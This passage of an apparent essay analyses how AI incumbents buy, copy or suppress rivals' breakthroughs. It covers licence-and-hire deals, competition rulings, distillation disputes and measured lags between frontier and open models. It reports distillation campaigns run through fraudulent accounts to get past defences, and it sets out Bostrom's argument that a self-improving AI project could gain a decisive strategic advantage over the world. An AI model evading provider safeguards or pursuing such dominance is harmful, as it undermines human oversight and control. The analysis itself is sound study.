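Under the October terms, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts had to verify it. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with others. If it used OpenAI's technology to do this before AGI was declared, its models had to stay within a limit on computing power, though that limit was well above the amount used to train the leading models of the time.

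These terms also treated the parts of a breakthrough differently. Model weights and architecture did not count as research, so Microsoft would have kept its rights to them after AGI. Unpublished training methods and models that OpenAI made only for internal use did count as research. If the panel had verified AGI in 2027, Microsoft could have kept selling OpenAI's released models until 2032, but it would have lost access to the methods for making the next ones and to any breakthrough that OpenAI kept to itself.

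Under the April terms, a declaration of AGI no longer affects OpenAI's payments to Microsoft or, as far as the announcement shows, Microsoft's licence to models and products. Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Decoder agrees. Their conclusion goes slightly further than the announcement, which says only that the payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention the panel, so it is unclear whether verifying AGI would still end Microsoft's access to research methods.

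Microsoft gave up its exclusive licence in the same agreement. OpenAI needed more computing power than Microsoft could provide and had found other suppliers. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI planned to use a large number of Amazon's chips. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action. Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI* cites a Financial Times report that Amazon had completed the investment by the end of July 2026 and held about 5 per cent. Microsoft had invested a little over $13 billion, about a quarter as much, and held about 27 per cent after the October restructuring.

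The early stake has paid off. Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre* puts Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI at $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, including both cloud services and revenue-share payments. But Microsoft doesn't control OpenAI. Its *Form 10-K* (2026) treats the holding as an equity-method investment, an accounting category for stakes that usually bring significant influence without control. Sweezy (2026), in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, describes Microsoft as free to compete directly with OpenAI and as building its own frontier models.

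Safety decisions are divided similarly. OpenAI's non-profit appoints the for-profit company's board. A safety committee can stop a model's release, under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of Delaware and California in 2025. Microsoft decides how its own products use the models it licenses. The October terms required "appropriate safety guardrails" for models made after AGI, but the public announcement didn't define those guardrails.

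### Inflection and the licence-and-hire deals

Microsoft's deal with Inflection is the best-documented licence-and-hire deal, largely because Britain's competition authority investigated it and published its reasoning. Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder, started Inflection in 2022 with Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman, who sat on Microsoft's board. The company built its own language models and a chatbot called Pi, and in 2023 it raised $1.3 billion from investors including Microsoft and Nvidia.

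In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of Inflection's roughly 70 employees, and put Suleyman in charge of its consumer AI products. According to press reports, Microsoft paid Inflection about $650 million, most of it for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models and about $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Inflection used the money to repay its investors with a modest profit. It stayed in business under a new chief executive and sold its technology to other companies.

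Microsoft's licence wasn't exclusive, so Inflection could still license the same models to anyone. But a language model becomes outdated within a year or two, and the people who would have developed its successor now worked for Microsoft. If the breakthrough lies mainly in what the staff know, a deal like this gives the incumbent most of what a takeover would. The licence lets the team keep using its earlier work without risking a lawsuit from its former employer.

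Safety obligations don't necessarily move with the staff. Inflection was a public benefit corporation and had signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House in 2023. Those obligations stayed with Inflection when most of the people whose work they covered left for Microsoft. This mattered less than it might have because Microsoft had signed the same commitments, but another buyer might not have signed them.

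Three later deals followed the same pattern. They involved Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities; Windsurf, which makes a coding assistant; and Groq, which designs chips for running AI models.

| Deal | Date | Reported sum | What the buyer licensed | Who moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Language-model technology | Founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, with about 30 staff |
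| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Some of its coding technology | Chief executive Varun Mohan, co-founder Douglas Chen and some researchers |
| Nvidia and Groq | December 2025 | $20 billion | Chip technology for running models | Founder Jonathan Ross, president Sunny Madra and other staff |

All three licences were non-exclusive. In the Character.AI deal, Google paid billions for a licence and the return of people it had once employed. One of them, Shazeer, had helped to invent the transformer at Google and left in 2021, after the company declined to release a chatbot he had worked on. Google already had the idea, the staff and a working product years before ChatGPT.

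An investor's stake in a company can get in the way of that company buying another. OpenAI agreed to buy the start-up Windsurf for about $3 billion, but the deal fell through. Press reports blamed the rights to OpenAI's technology that Microsoft held as an investor. Those rights would have given Microsoft access to the technology of Windsurf, which competed with Microsoft's own coding assistant. Google then hired Windsurf's leaders, and within days another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of the company.

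### When buying fails

The efficiency effect predicts that an incumbent will outbid a newcomer for an advance, but the incumbent can buy it only if the owner is willing to sell. In February 2025 a group of investors led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the non-profit that controls OpenAI. Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and now owned a competitor, xAI. Altman publicly refused the offer within hours. Four days later the board rejected it unanimously, and its chairman, Bret Taylor, said OpenAI was not for sale. Musk's lawyers said he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI gave up its plan to become an ordinary for-profit company, so the bid may have been partly meant to obstruct that plan.

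On paper, the non-profit did well by refusing the bid. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft's stake of about 27 per cent was worth about $135 billion, which implies a value of roughly $500 billion for the whole company. At that valuation, the non-profit's 26 per cent was worth about $130 billion, a third more than Musk had offered, and the non-profit kept the right to appoint the board. But the valuation reflects the price investors put on the shares, and the non-profit could not sell its whole stake at that price.

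Founders who refuse to sell can still lose colleagues to the would-be buyer. In 2025 Meta reportedly tried to buy Sutskever's new company, Safe Superintelligence. He refused, and Meta instead hired the startup's chief executive, Daniel Gross. Sutskever kept the company and its research, but he had to run it himself.

Refusing an incumbent's offer is also easier when other investors will provide the money. Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI mattered so much in 2019 because few others would have given a research laboratory that sum. In March 2025 a group led by SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, agreed to put up to $40 billion into OpenAI at a valuation of $300 billion. An investor who wants only a share of the profits has no reason to shelve the project and can leave the founders in charge. An incumbent that wants to own the technology can't easily offer founders that control.

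The challenger may eventually become too expensive to buy. Microsoft made a net profit of $133.7 billion in the year to June 2026, according to its annual report. At the valuations Kiplinger gave, OpenAI would cost it more than six years of that profit and Anthropic about nine. The incumbent could pay partly in shares, but the challenger's owners would then hold a large part of the combined company. Buying early avoids this problem, but the incumbent must then choose among start-ups before it can tell which has something worth owning.

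### What the competition authorities have concluded

Authorities in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union can stop a merger that would seriously harm competition. The clearest example in the AI supply chain is Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm, whose chip designs many of Nvidia's competitors use. Nvidia agreed to the purchase in 2020 and abandoned it in 2022 after the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued to block it. Stakes and licence-and-hire deals are harder to judge, because an authority must first decide whether they count as mergers.

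In September 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that it could review the Inflection deal as a merger, because Microsoft had taken on almost the whole team and its know-how as well as the licence. It then cleared the deal because Pi had very few British users and the CMA did not consider Inflection a strong competitor to other developers of language models.

The CMA took until March 2025 to conclude that Microsoft had been able to influence OpenAI's policy since 2019 but had never gained control of the company, so there was no new merger to review. It also declined to investigate further the stakes that Google and Amazon had bought in Anthropic, because it found that Google had not gained enough influence for its investment to count as a merger and that Amazon's deal fell below the thresholds for review. An incumbent that is careful about its voting rights can therefore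 get considerable access without a merger investigation. Since January 2025 the CMA has had wider powers to review large companies' purchases of firms too small to meet the usual tests.

The European Commission also regarded the Inflection deal as a merger, but it never ruled on whether the deal harmed competition. Inflection's sales were too small for an automatic review, so the Commission had relied on requests from seven member countries. In September 2024, in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that countries could not refer deals they had no power to review themselves. The seven then withdrew their requests. Countries with such powers can still refer a deal, as Italy did when Nvidia bought Run:ai, a start-up whose software divides AI chips among jobs. The Commission cleared that purchase in December 2024. It had also looked at Microsoft's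 stake in OpenAI and found, as the CMA later did, that Microsoft had not gained control.

American law requires companies to notify the government before a large purchase of shares or assets. An exclusive licence can count as an asset, but a non-exclusive licence generally doesn't, and neither does hiring people. This gives companies a reason to choose non-exclusive licences, although the authorities can still challenge a deal that nobody had to report. In a January 2025 study, FTC staff warned that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers could make it harder for developers to change suppliers, and could give cloud companies sensitive information about their rivals. The staff did not find that any of the partnerships broke the law. The FTC reportedly opened an inquiry into the Inflection deal in 2024, and in January 2026 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency would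 examine deals of this kind more closely.

None of the three authorities has published a decision blocking or undoing a licence-and-hire deal with an AI company. Under the British and European decisions, such a deal can count as a merger when most of a team moves. The CMA cleared Microsoft's deal with Inflection mainly because Inflection was weak, so a buyer that hired away most of a leading developer's staff would face a harder review than Microsoft did.

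### The purchases of 2026

In 2026 Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought outright Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding assistant, for $60 billion, and the deal went through quickly. According to Associated Press' *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026), SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, said in April that it had the right to buy Cursor or to pay $10 billion to work with it. In June, days after its shares began trading, it chose to buy. SatNews' *SpaceX Finalizes Regulatory Procedures to Close $60 Billion Acquisition of AI Platform* (2026) reported that the regulatory process ended on 13 August, and the deal took effect the next day.

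The April agreement offered one way around the disclosure problem described in the previous section. SpaceX could work with Cursor's team before deciding whether to pay the full price, and Cursor would have received $10 billion even if SpaceX had decided against buying. If SpaceX owed that money either way, its decision in June was whether owning Cursor was worth another $50 billion.

Cursor competed with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex but relied heavily on those companies' models. Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Musk's AI business had few corporate customers before the deal. SpaceX therefore had little coding business of its own to protect, and the purchase did little to remove a rival. SpaceX mainly gained Cursor's customers among professional programmers. Cursor secured a supplier by gaining access to SpaceX's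 large stock of AI chips, and the two companies released a joint model, Grok 4.5, in July. A company that had been both a customer and a competitor of Anthropic and OpenAI now belonged to another developer of large models. SpaceX also rents computing power to Anthropic and Google.

Hugging Face runs the main website where developers share open models and data. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that Nvidia had confirmed buying the company for $12.93 billion and had promised to leave the site open. The purchase gave Nvidia a channel to the developers who decide which chips to run their models on. It didn't remove a direct rival, because Hugging Face doesn't make chips, and it didn't secure a supplier in the usual sense. The promise matters because the site also serves people who use other companies' chips, and Nvidia could now favor its own customers. The earlier Groq deal came closer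 to removing a rival, because Groq's chips competed with Nvidia's and many of the people who designed them now work for Nvidia.

### How well Goertzel's prediction has held up

Goertzel's prediction that Google would buy an AGI rather than build it is hard to settle, because people still disagree about whether any existing system counts as AGI. He was right that Google would turn to a small company with AGI as its goal. A reader who replied to his post was arguably even more accurate, expecting Google to wait until AGI research had produced something concrete. The reader also observed that Google often bought companies "just for the people", which fairly describes the DeepMind, Character.AI and Windsurf deals.

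But Google bought DeepMind years before today's general systems existed, and much of what went into them came from outside DeepMind. Google's own researchers invented the transformer. OpenAI, which Google didn't own, showed how much could be achieved by training ever larger versions of it, and Anthropic, in which Google has only a minority stake, became another leading developer. The Gemini models come from a laboratory that Google made by merging DeepMind with its own in-house laboratory. If Google announces an AGI, it will be hard to say whether the company bought or built it.

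Goertzel's prediction has held up better than his reasoning. He thought Google's engineering culture would force it to buy. But Google could have led with its own engineers' work, and in Shazeer's case it had a working chatbot that it chose not to release. It later paid to bring him back for another chance at an advance it had already had in-house.

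## Copying the breakthrough or overtaking the rival

An incumbent that can't buy a challenger can still copy its advance or overtake it. Both responses take time, and their value depends on the challenger's lead, which is the time or capability that separates the front-runner from the next developer. In the invented example used earlier, the challenger spent 20 to turn its advance into a product and earned 50 from it. Suppose the 50 arrives evenly over two years and stops as soon as the incumbent has a copy. The challenger then needs a lead of almost ten months to recover its costs. With a lead of four months, it takes in about 8 and loses about 12. A real challenger would keep some customers after the copy appeared, so it could break even with a somewhat shorter lead.

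A follower has to learn that the advance exists, work out how to reproduce it, and build and release a system that uses it. Copying saves much more time on working out the method than on building the system. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research institute that tracks AI progress, points out that a company that knew a rival's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months for a training run. The rival would keep improving in the meantime. A follower can therefore copy every advance and still never catch up. To overtake the rival, it has to improve faster, which usually takes more computing power or a better idea of its own.

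### How an advance spreads

A company can copy a rival's breakthrough most easily when the rival publishes it. Google's researchers published the transformer in June 2017, and OpenAI released its first GPT model, built on the same design, a year later. Developers have since become more careful about what they publish. OpenAI left the model's size, its training data and most of the method out of its technical report on GPT-4 in March 2023, citing competition as one of the reasons.

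Once a result is public, other developers know it can be achieved, even if the method stays secret. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which several runners managed soon after Roger Bannister ran the first one. A research manager who wouldn't have spent a year's budget on an unproven idea may do so once a competitor has shown that it works. After DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, using limited public information. Within months of OpenAI's first reasoning model, which worked through a problem at length before answering, several companies had built their own.

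Hiring spreads the know-how that publications leave out. Britain allows the non-compete clauses that Google reportedly used at DeepMind, but California, where Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally doesn't enforce them. Hiring favours incumbents. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living. But researchers also leave rich companies for poorer ones.

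Theft can be the fastest way to obtain a rival's breakthrough. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and about a week later somebody posted them online. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. Stolen weights give the thief the whole model at once, but not the skill to build the next one. A large American company would run a serious legal risk by using them, since rivals could sue it and prosecutors could charge its staff.

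### What distillation does and doesn't transfer

Distillation needs no access to a rival's staff or files. A developer sends many questions to a strong model (the teacher), records its answers and trains another model (the student) to produce similar ones. In the version Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, the student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible answer. A paying customer normally sees only the teacher's text, but that can be enough to train a student, especially if it includes the reasoning that led to the answer.

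Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. DeepSeek, for example, used its reasoning model R1 to train several sizes of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition. The distilled Qwen model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) scored 72.6 per cent, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens, or pieces of words, which is very little by the field's standards.

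The student learns the skills its developer asked the teacher about, which may be the ones that well-known tests measure. OpenAI's smaller "mini" models, for example, tend to do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual recall. Distillation also doesn't reveal the teacher's training methods. A model usually has to learn to reason across many kinds of task through large-scale trial and error, and the student's developer still needs the computers and practice problems for that.

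The student model also may not inherit the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep them, so dangerous abilities could spread without protections. This is hard to dispute for safeguards that are separate programs monitoring how customers use a model, because those programs stay with the company that runs them. It is less clear how much of a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests carries over, and Anthropic offered no measurements.

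Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can make up for a several-fold difference in computing power, but probably not a tenfold one. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

An incumbent, by contrast, would usually have more computing power than the challenger it wants to copy, so it would need the challenger's outputs less and gain more from learning the method. It would also be an easier target for a lawsuit. OpenAI's terms, for instance, generally forbid customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing ones. A court could order Google to pay for breaching such terms, but it could do little about a company in Hangzhou.

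### The distillation disputes

OpenAI first publicly accused DeepSeek of distillation in January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1. It told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of this but didn't publish the evidence. According to the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work in a February 2026 memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives. OpenAI also described new methods of getting around its defences, and The News quoted a passage from the memo about accounts associated with DeepSeek employees.

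DeepSeek had already answered part of the charge in September 2025, when Nature published its R1 paper. The company said it hadn't deliberately trained R1 on reasoning from OpenAI's models, but accepted that the web pages used to train the underlying model could have contained text written by OpenAI's models. OpenAI also got little sympathy from writers and newspapers, some of whom were suing it for training on their work without permission.

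Anthropic published more detail in February 2026, when it accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) summarised a later report that named seven developers and gave much larger numbers.

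| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in the later report |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Named again |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu | Not named | Over 3.4 million in June and July |

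Anthropic said it had linked the February campaigns to particular companies through internet addresses, payment methods and other account data. Some of the data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax allegedly switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic is well placed to know who uses its service, so this is reasonable evidence that the companies collected Claude's answers, but weaker evidence of how much their models improved as a result.

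Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from its 13 million exchanges, or about 7,700 tokens from each. If DeepSeek's exchanges were of similar length, the 150,000 reported in February would have produced only about 1.2 billion tokens, less than a third of what it takes to distil R1. That is too little to explain DeepSeek's progress up to then, unless it also used other models or accounts that Anthropic missed. The July figures, however, would be large enough to matter.

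American officials went further than the companies in September 2026, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. In it, they accused six Chinese developers of making distillation the core of their strategy, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies also said that DeepSeek had used distillation to train R1 and its earlier model V3, which contradicts DeepSeek's account.

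Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, they told American officials in July that they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing specific. By September, Martindale (2026) was reporting in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China had threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its models. The Straits Times article also describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents, which is useful because it doesn't depend on the accusers' own records. The review found that distillation of American models had spread from universities into ordinary industry, but it doesn't settle how much distillation contributed to any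 leading Chinese model.

Defences can slow distillation. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reported Anthropic's claim that new measures had cut it by 90 to 99 per cent. The company admitted that it had turned away significant revenue to do so and hadn't yet faced a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get past them. Some of the copying may have moved to OpenAI's models, as sources cited in IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* said that the restrictions had pushed Chinese developers towards them. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, and nobody has published technical records that would confirm the newest claims. If they are true, a developer that protects its own model may do little to preserve its lead while a competitor sells something nearly as good.

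### How long leads have lasted

The best-known case of rapid copying began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months later, and published the weights and an account of how it had trained the model. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a test of machine-learning programming called WeirdML, calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model but finds that it hadn't fully caught up. The same test suggests that earlier leads were longer, since an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4.

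More recent estimates mostly compare closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of capability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measured hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared DeepSeek's V4 Pro with the leading American models.

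| Estimate | What it compares | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open and best closed models on a general index | 4 months on average |
| AISI, 2026 | Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro with earlier closed models on hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | V4 Pro with American models in five subjects | About 8 months |

Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag depends on a generous definition of catching up. For each day, it took the best open model and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the lag grows to six months. Epoch AI also warns that its estimate may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies don't always release their best models.

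In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 performed about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, including a 32-step break-in to a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025, so closed models' lead had shortened. AISI cautioned that this didn't show whether open models would match the unusually large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both closed models, had made in April 2026. A later update to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open models six to seven months behind on hacking.

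CAISI's results help explain why the estimates differ. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro appeared about two months behind, but CAISI included tests whose questions weren't public. On one of these, which involves rewriting programs in a different language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent, against 60 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 78 for GPT-5.5. On three mathematics competitions, V4 Pro scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 or within a point or two of it. A follower seems to catch up soonest on skills that everyone can measure, so a challenger may keep its lead longer in work that no public test covers.

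The same problem makes predictions hard to check. In May 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) noted that ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on key benchmarks. But strong results on general benchmarks don't refute a claim about hacking, and Epoch AI's later figure for hacking falls within Amodei's range.

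Most of these followers had far less computing power than the companies they were chasing, so an incumbent such as Google should be able to respond faster. Google did so with reasoning models, releasing the experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in December 2024, about 14 weeks after o1-preview and a month before R1.

Leads used to last longer in other industries. In *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), the economist Edwin Mansfield and two colleagues studied 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Imitating a product took about 70 per cent as long as developing it and cost about 65 per cent as much. Competitors imitated about 60 per cent of the patented products within four years. In a 1985 survey of 100 American companies, Mansfield found that rivals generally learned the details of a new product or process within about a year.

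A four-month delay looks short next to those figures, but Mansfield measured the imitator's development time, not the gap between two releases. DeepSeek may have started work on reasoning before it saw o1. The costs are hard to compare too. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of the training computation of o1, though it calls the figure for o1 speculative, and training is only part of the cost. MiniMax and Zhipu still use more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, so they still have to do most of the research, even when copying. In about one case in seven in Mansfield's sample, imitation cost at least as much as the original development, often because the innovator had know-how that the imitator lacked.

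### Google's response to ChatGPT

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google already had most of what it needed to compete. It had the transformer, the unreleased chatbot, its own AI chips (TPUs), and PaLM, one of the largest language models of the time. But OpenAI had a product that people were using, and analysts estimated that it had about 100 million users within two months.

The New York Times reported in December that Google's management had declared a "code red". In February 2023 Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, with an advertisement in which Bard made a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bard opened to the public in March, and Google merged its two AI laboratories in April. In 2024 it moved the remaining teams that built large models into DeepMind, followed by the team responsible for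 the Gemini app (formerly Bard). This put the people who trained the models in the same organisation as the people who turned them into a product.

Google drew level at quite different times depending on the measure.

| Measure | When Google drew level | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Google's own test results | December 2023, when it announced Gemini Ultra as better than GPT-4 | The headline comparison used different prompting methods for the two models |
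| Votes by users who compare anonymous answers on the Chatbot Arena website | August 2024 | Voters may reward style as well as ability |
| Epoch AI's index | November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5, against 149.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 | The margins of error overlap |
| Number of users | Not by late 2025, when Google reported 650 million a month for its app and OpenAI reported 800 million a week for ChatGPT | The companies counted over different periods |

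The index is the best of these measures of general ability because it combines many tests, and it suggests that Google took three years to catch up. Soon after Gemini 3 came out, Altman declared his own code red at OpenAI. OpenAI regained a tiny lead on the index in December 2025 with GPT-5.2. Google went ahead again in February 2026, at 156.6, but OpenAI's best model had reached 159.4 by late April, and Google's best score was still 156.6 at the end of May. Google had caught up with OpenAI and briefly overtaken it, but had not established a lasting lead.

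Computing power made this possible. Alphabet's capital spending rose from $31 billion in 2022 to about $91 billion in 2025, much of it on data centres and the equipment in them. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an April 2026 finding that Google controlled more AI computing power than anyone else, largely because of its TPUs. That fits the earlier estimate that computing power explains most of the performance of the best models.

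But Google had plenty of computing power in 2022, and it still took three years. Meta also had money, data centres and billions of users, but its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in April 2025. Meta then spent heavily on new researchers and reorganised its AI work. A year later its Muse Spark model scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, a point below OpenAI's recent GPT-5.4. Both companies used their computing power much more effectively once management had put the right people in charge of it and made the work a priority.

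Google also copied OpenAI, first by making a chatbot a mass-market product and later by releasing a reasoning model. The technique of training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers was already public, and DeepMind's researchers had helped develop it. The Information reported in 2023 that a Google engineer, Jacob Devlin, had resigned after warning colleagues that Bard's training used ChatGPT's answers. Google denied training Bard on ChatGPT data. Even if Devlin was right, using ChatGPT's answers can't explain how Google's models matched OpenAI's best two years later.

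An incumbent with as many customers as Google has time to catch up with a rival. The AI answers on Google's search page reached more than two billion people a month by July 2025, although putting them there didn't make its models more capable. Its search revenue grew from $162 billion in 2022 to $198 billion in 2024, while it was still behind by most measures. In January 2026 Apple agreed to base its own AI models on Gemini, which gave Google another large audience. In the earlier example, the incumbent's profit fell from 100 to 30 once the challenger launched. Google had seen no comparable fall by the time it caught up.

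A challenger's lead over Google also seems to have shortened. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Google took eleven months to offer the public a roughly equal model. For reasoning models the delay was 14 weeks, although Google's first one was only an experimental release.

### When no response comes in time

Every response described so far takes months. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a front-runner whose rivals might not have that long. He argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world completely.

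Bostrom's argument begins with an equation for the speed at which an AI system improves:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of well-directed effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. Bostrom expected the system to supply most of it after a crossover point. Each improvement would then increase the effort available for the next, and progress would accelerate as long as recalcitrance didn't rise too quickly.

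Bostrom then compared the speed of this process with how far apart competing projects were likely to be. In past technological races, the runner-up was typically a few months to a few years behind. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, and the United States launched a satellite four months after the Soviet Union. If an AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within hours or days, a project four months behind would still be working on its own system when the race ended. If the change took decades, several projects would probably go through it together. Bostrom thought a change lasting months or years could lead to either outcome.

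The same lead in time produces a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. Suppose two developers improve at the same rate, one of them four months behind, and that ability can be measured on a scale where doubling means something. If ability doubles every year, the leader's ability is always about 26 per cent greater than the other's. If it doubles every month, the leader's ability is 16 times the other's, and if it doubles every week, more than 100,000 times.

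The economist Robin Hanson had argued against such a takeover in a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, and he did so again in 2014 after reading Bostrom. Hanson thought that intelligence consists of many tools and pieces of knowledge, so progress comes from many separate improvements. To take over, a single project would have to improve itself faster than the rest of the world could improve everything else. He also expected advances to leak out and developers to trade them, so a project that bought and sold tools would grow faster than one that worked alone in secret. He pointed out that Britain grew rich by starting the Industrial Revolution, but other countries copied it and traded with it, and it didn't leave them permanently behind.

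Yudkowsky replied that a few deep insights might matter more than a large collection of tools, and that an AI able to redesign itself would have little reason to trade. Bostrom's argument about speed also affects Hanson's point about leaks, because a leaked method helps a rival only if the rival has time to use it. In Bostrom's fastest case, the three months that a training run might take would be far too long. But the leader may need new training runs too, and then it could hardly finish the whole process in days unless it found ways to improve that needed little new training.

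The record up to 2026 supports Hanson's view on leaks. Rivals have matched important advances within months, by several routes, and even fierce competitors do business with each other. SpaceX, for example, rents computing power to Anthropic and Google. Hanson was less accurate about the form progress would take. The leading developers sell access to finished models, but they don't build those models from parts bought from one another. Each trains one very large general system, which only a few companies can afford to do.

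The delays measured so far, mostly four to eight months, are long compared with Bostrom's fast case and short compared with his slow one. They date from a period when people did most of the research. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that AI systems were speeding up their developers' work noticeably but not decisively. It expected this to change within a few years, which could widen the gap between the leaders and everyone else.

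Secrecy makes the measured delays even less reassuring. They run from one public release to another, so they leave out the time each developer kept its system private. The real lead is the measured lead plus the time the leader waited before releasing, minus the time the follower waited. OpenAI finished training an early version of GPT-4 in August 2022 and released the model in March 2023, a wait of about seven months. If a leader waits that long and a follower with a measured delay of four months releases immediately, the real lead is about eleven months. The gap can also widen suddenly. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend on its index of hacking ability.

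Keeping a system inside the company also closes most of the routes by which rivals catch up. They can't distil a model they can't query or be encouraged by a result they haven't heard about. Only departing staff and theft would remain, and either might take longer than Bostrom's argument allows. Hanson's reply is weakest here because it assumes that secrecy greatly disadvantages a project. A company whose AI was rapidly improving its own research might accept a few months of lost sales.

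A small challenger would find this harder than Google would. It probably rents its computers from one of the incumbents, and it needs investors who will keep paying the rent while it has nothing to sell. The incumbent would see any sudden increase in the challenger's computing use on the bills it issues, even if it couldn't see the reason.

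## Suppressing the breakthrough

Suppression can mean buying a project to end it, holding back something a company's own staff invented, or denying a rival the inputs or customers it needs. Each can keep an advance off the market. But companies also routinely close failing projects, delay unfinished products and drop troublesome customers, so a charge of suppression needs evidence of why the company acted.

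| Conduct | Ordinary explanation | Evidence of an intent to suppress |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a project to end it | The project was failing, or the buyer wanted the staff | The buyer sold a competing product, the project was healthy before the sale, and the buyer then used neither the technology nor the team |
| Holding back one's own invention | The product was unsafe, unreliable or too expensive to run | The invention worked, and internal documents give harm to an existing product as the reason for not selling it |
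| Denying a rival inputs or customers | The rival broke its contract, or the supplier was short of capacity | The supplier gives up profitable sales and treats rivals worse than other customers with the same record |

### Killer acquisitions in the drug industry

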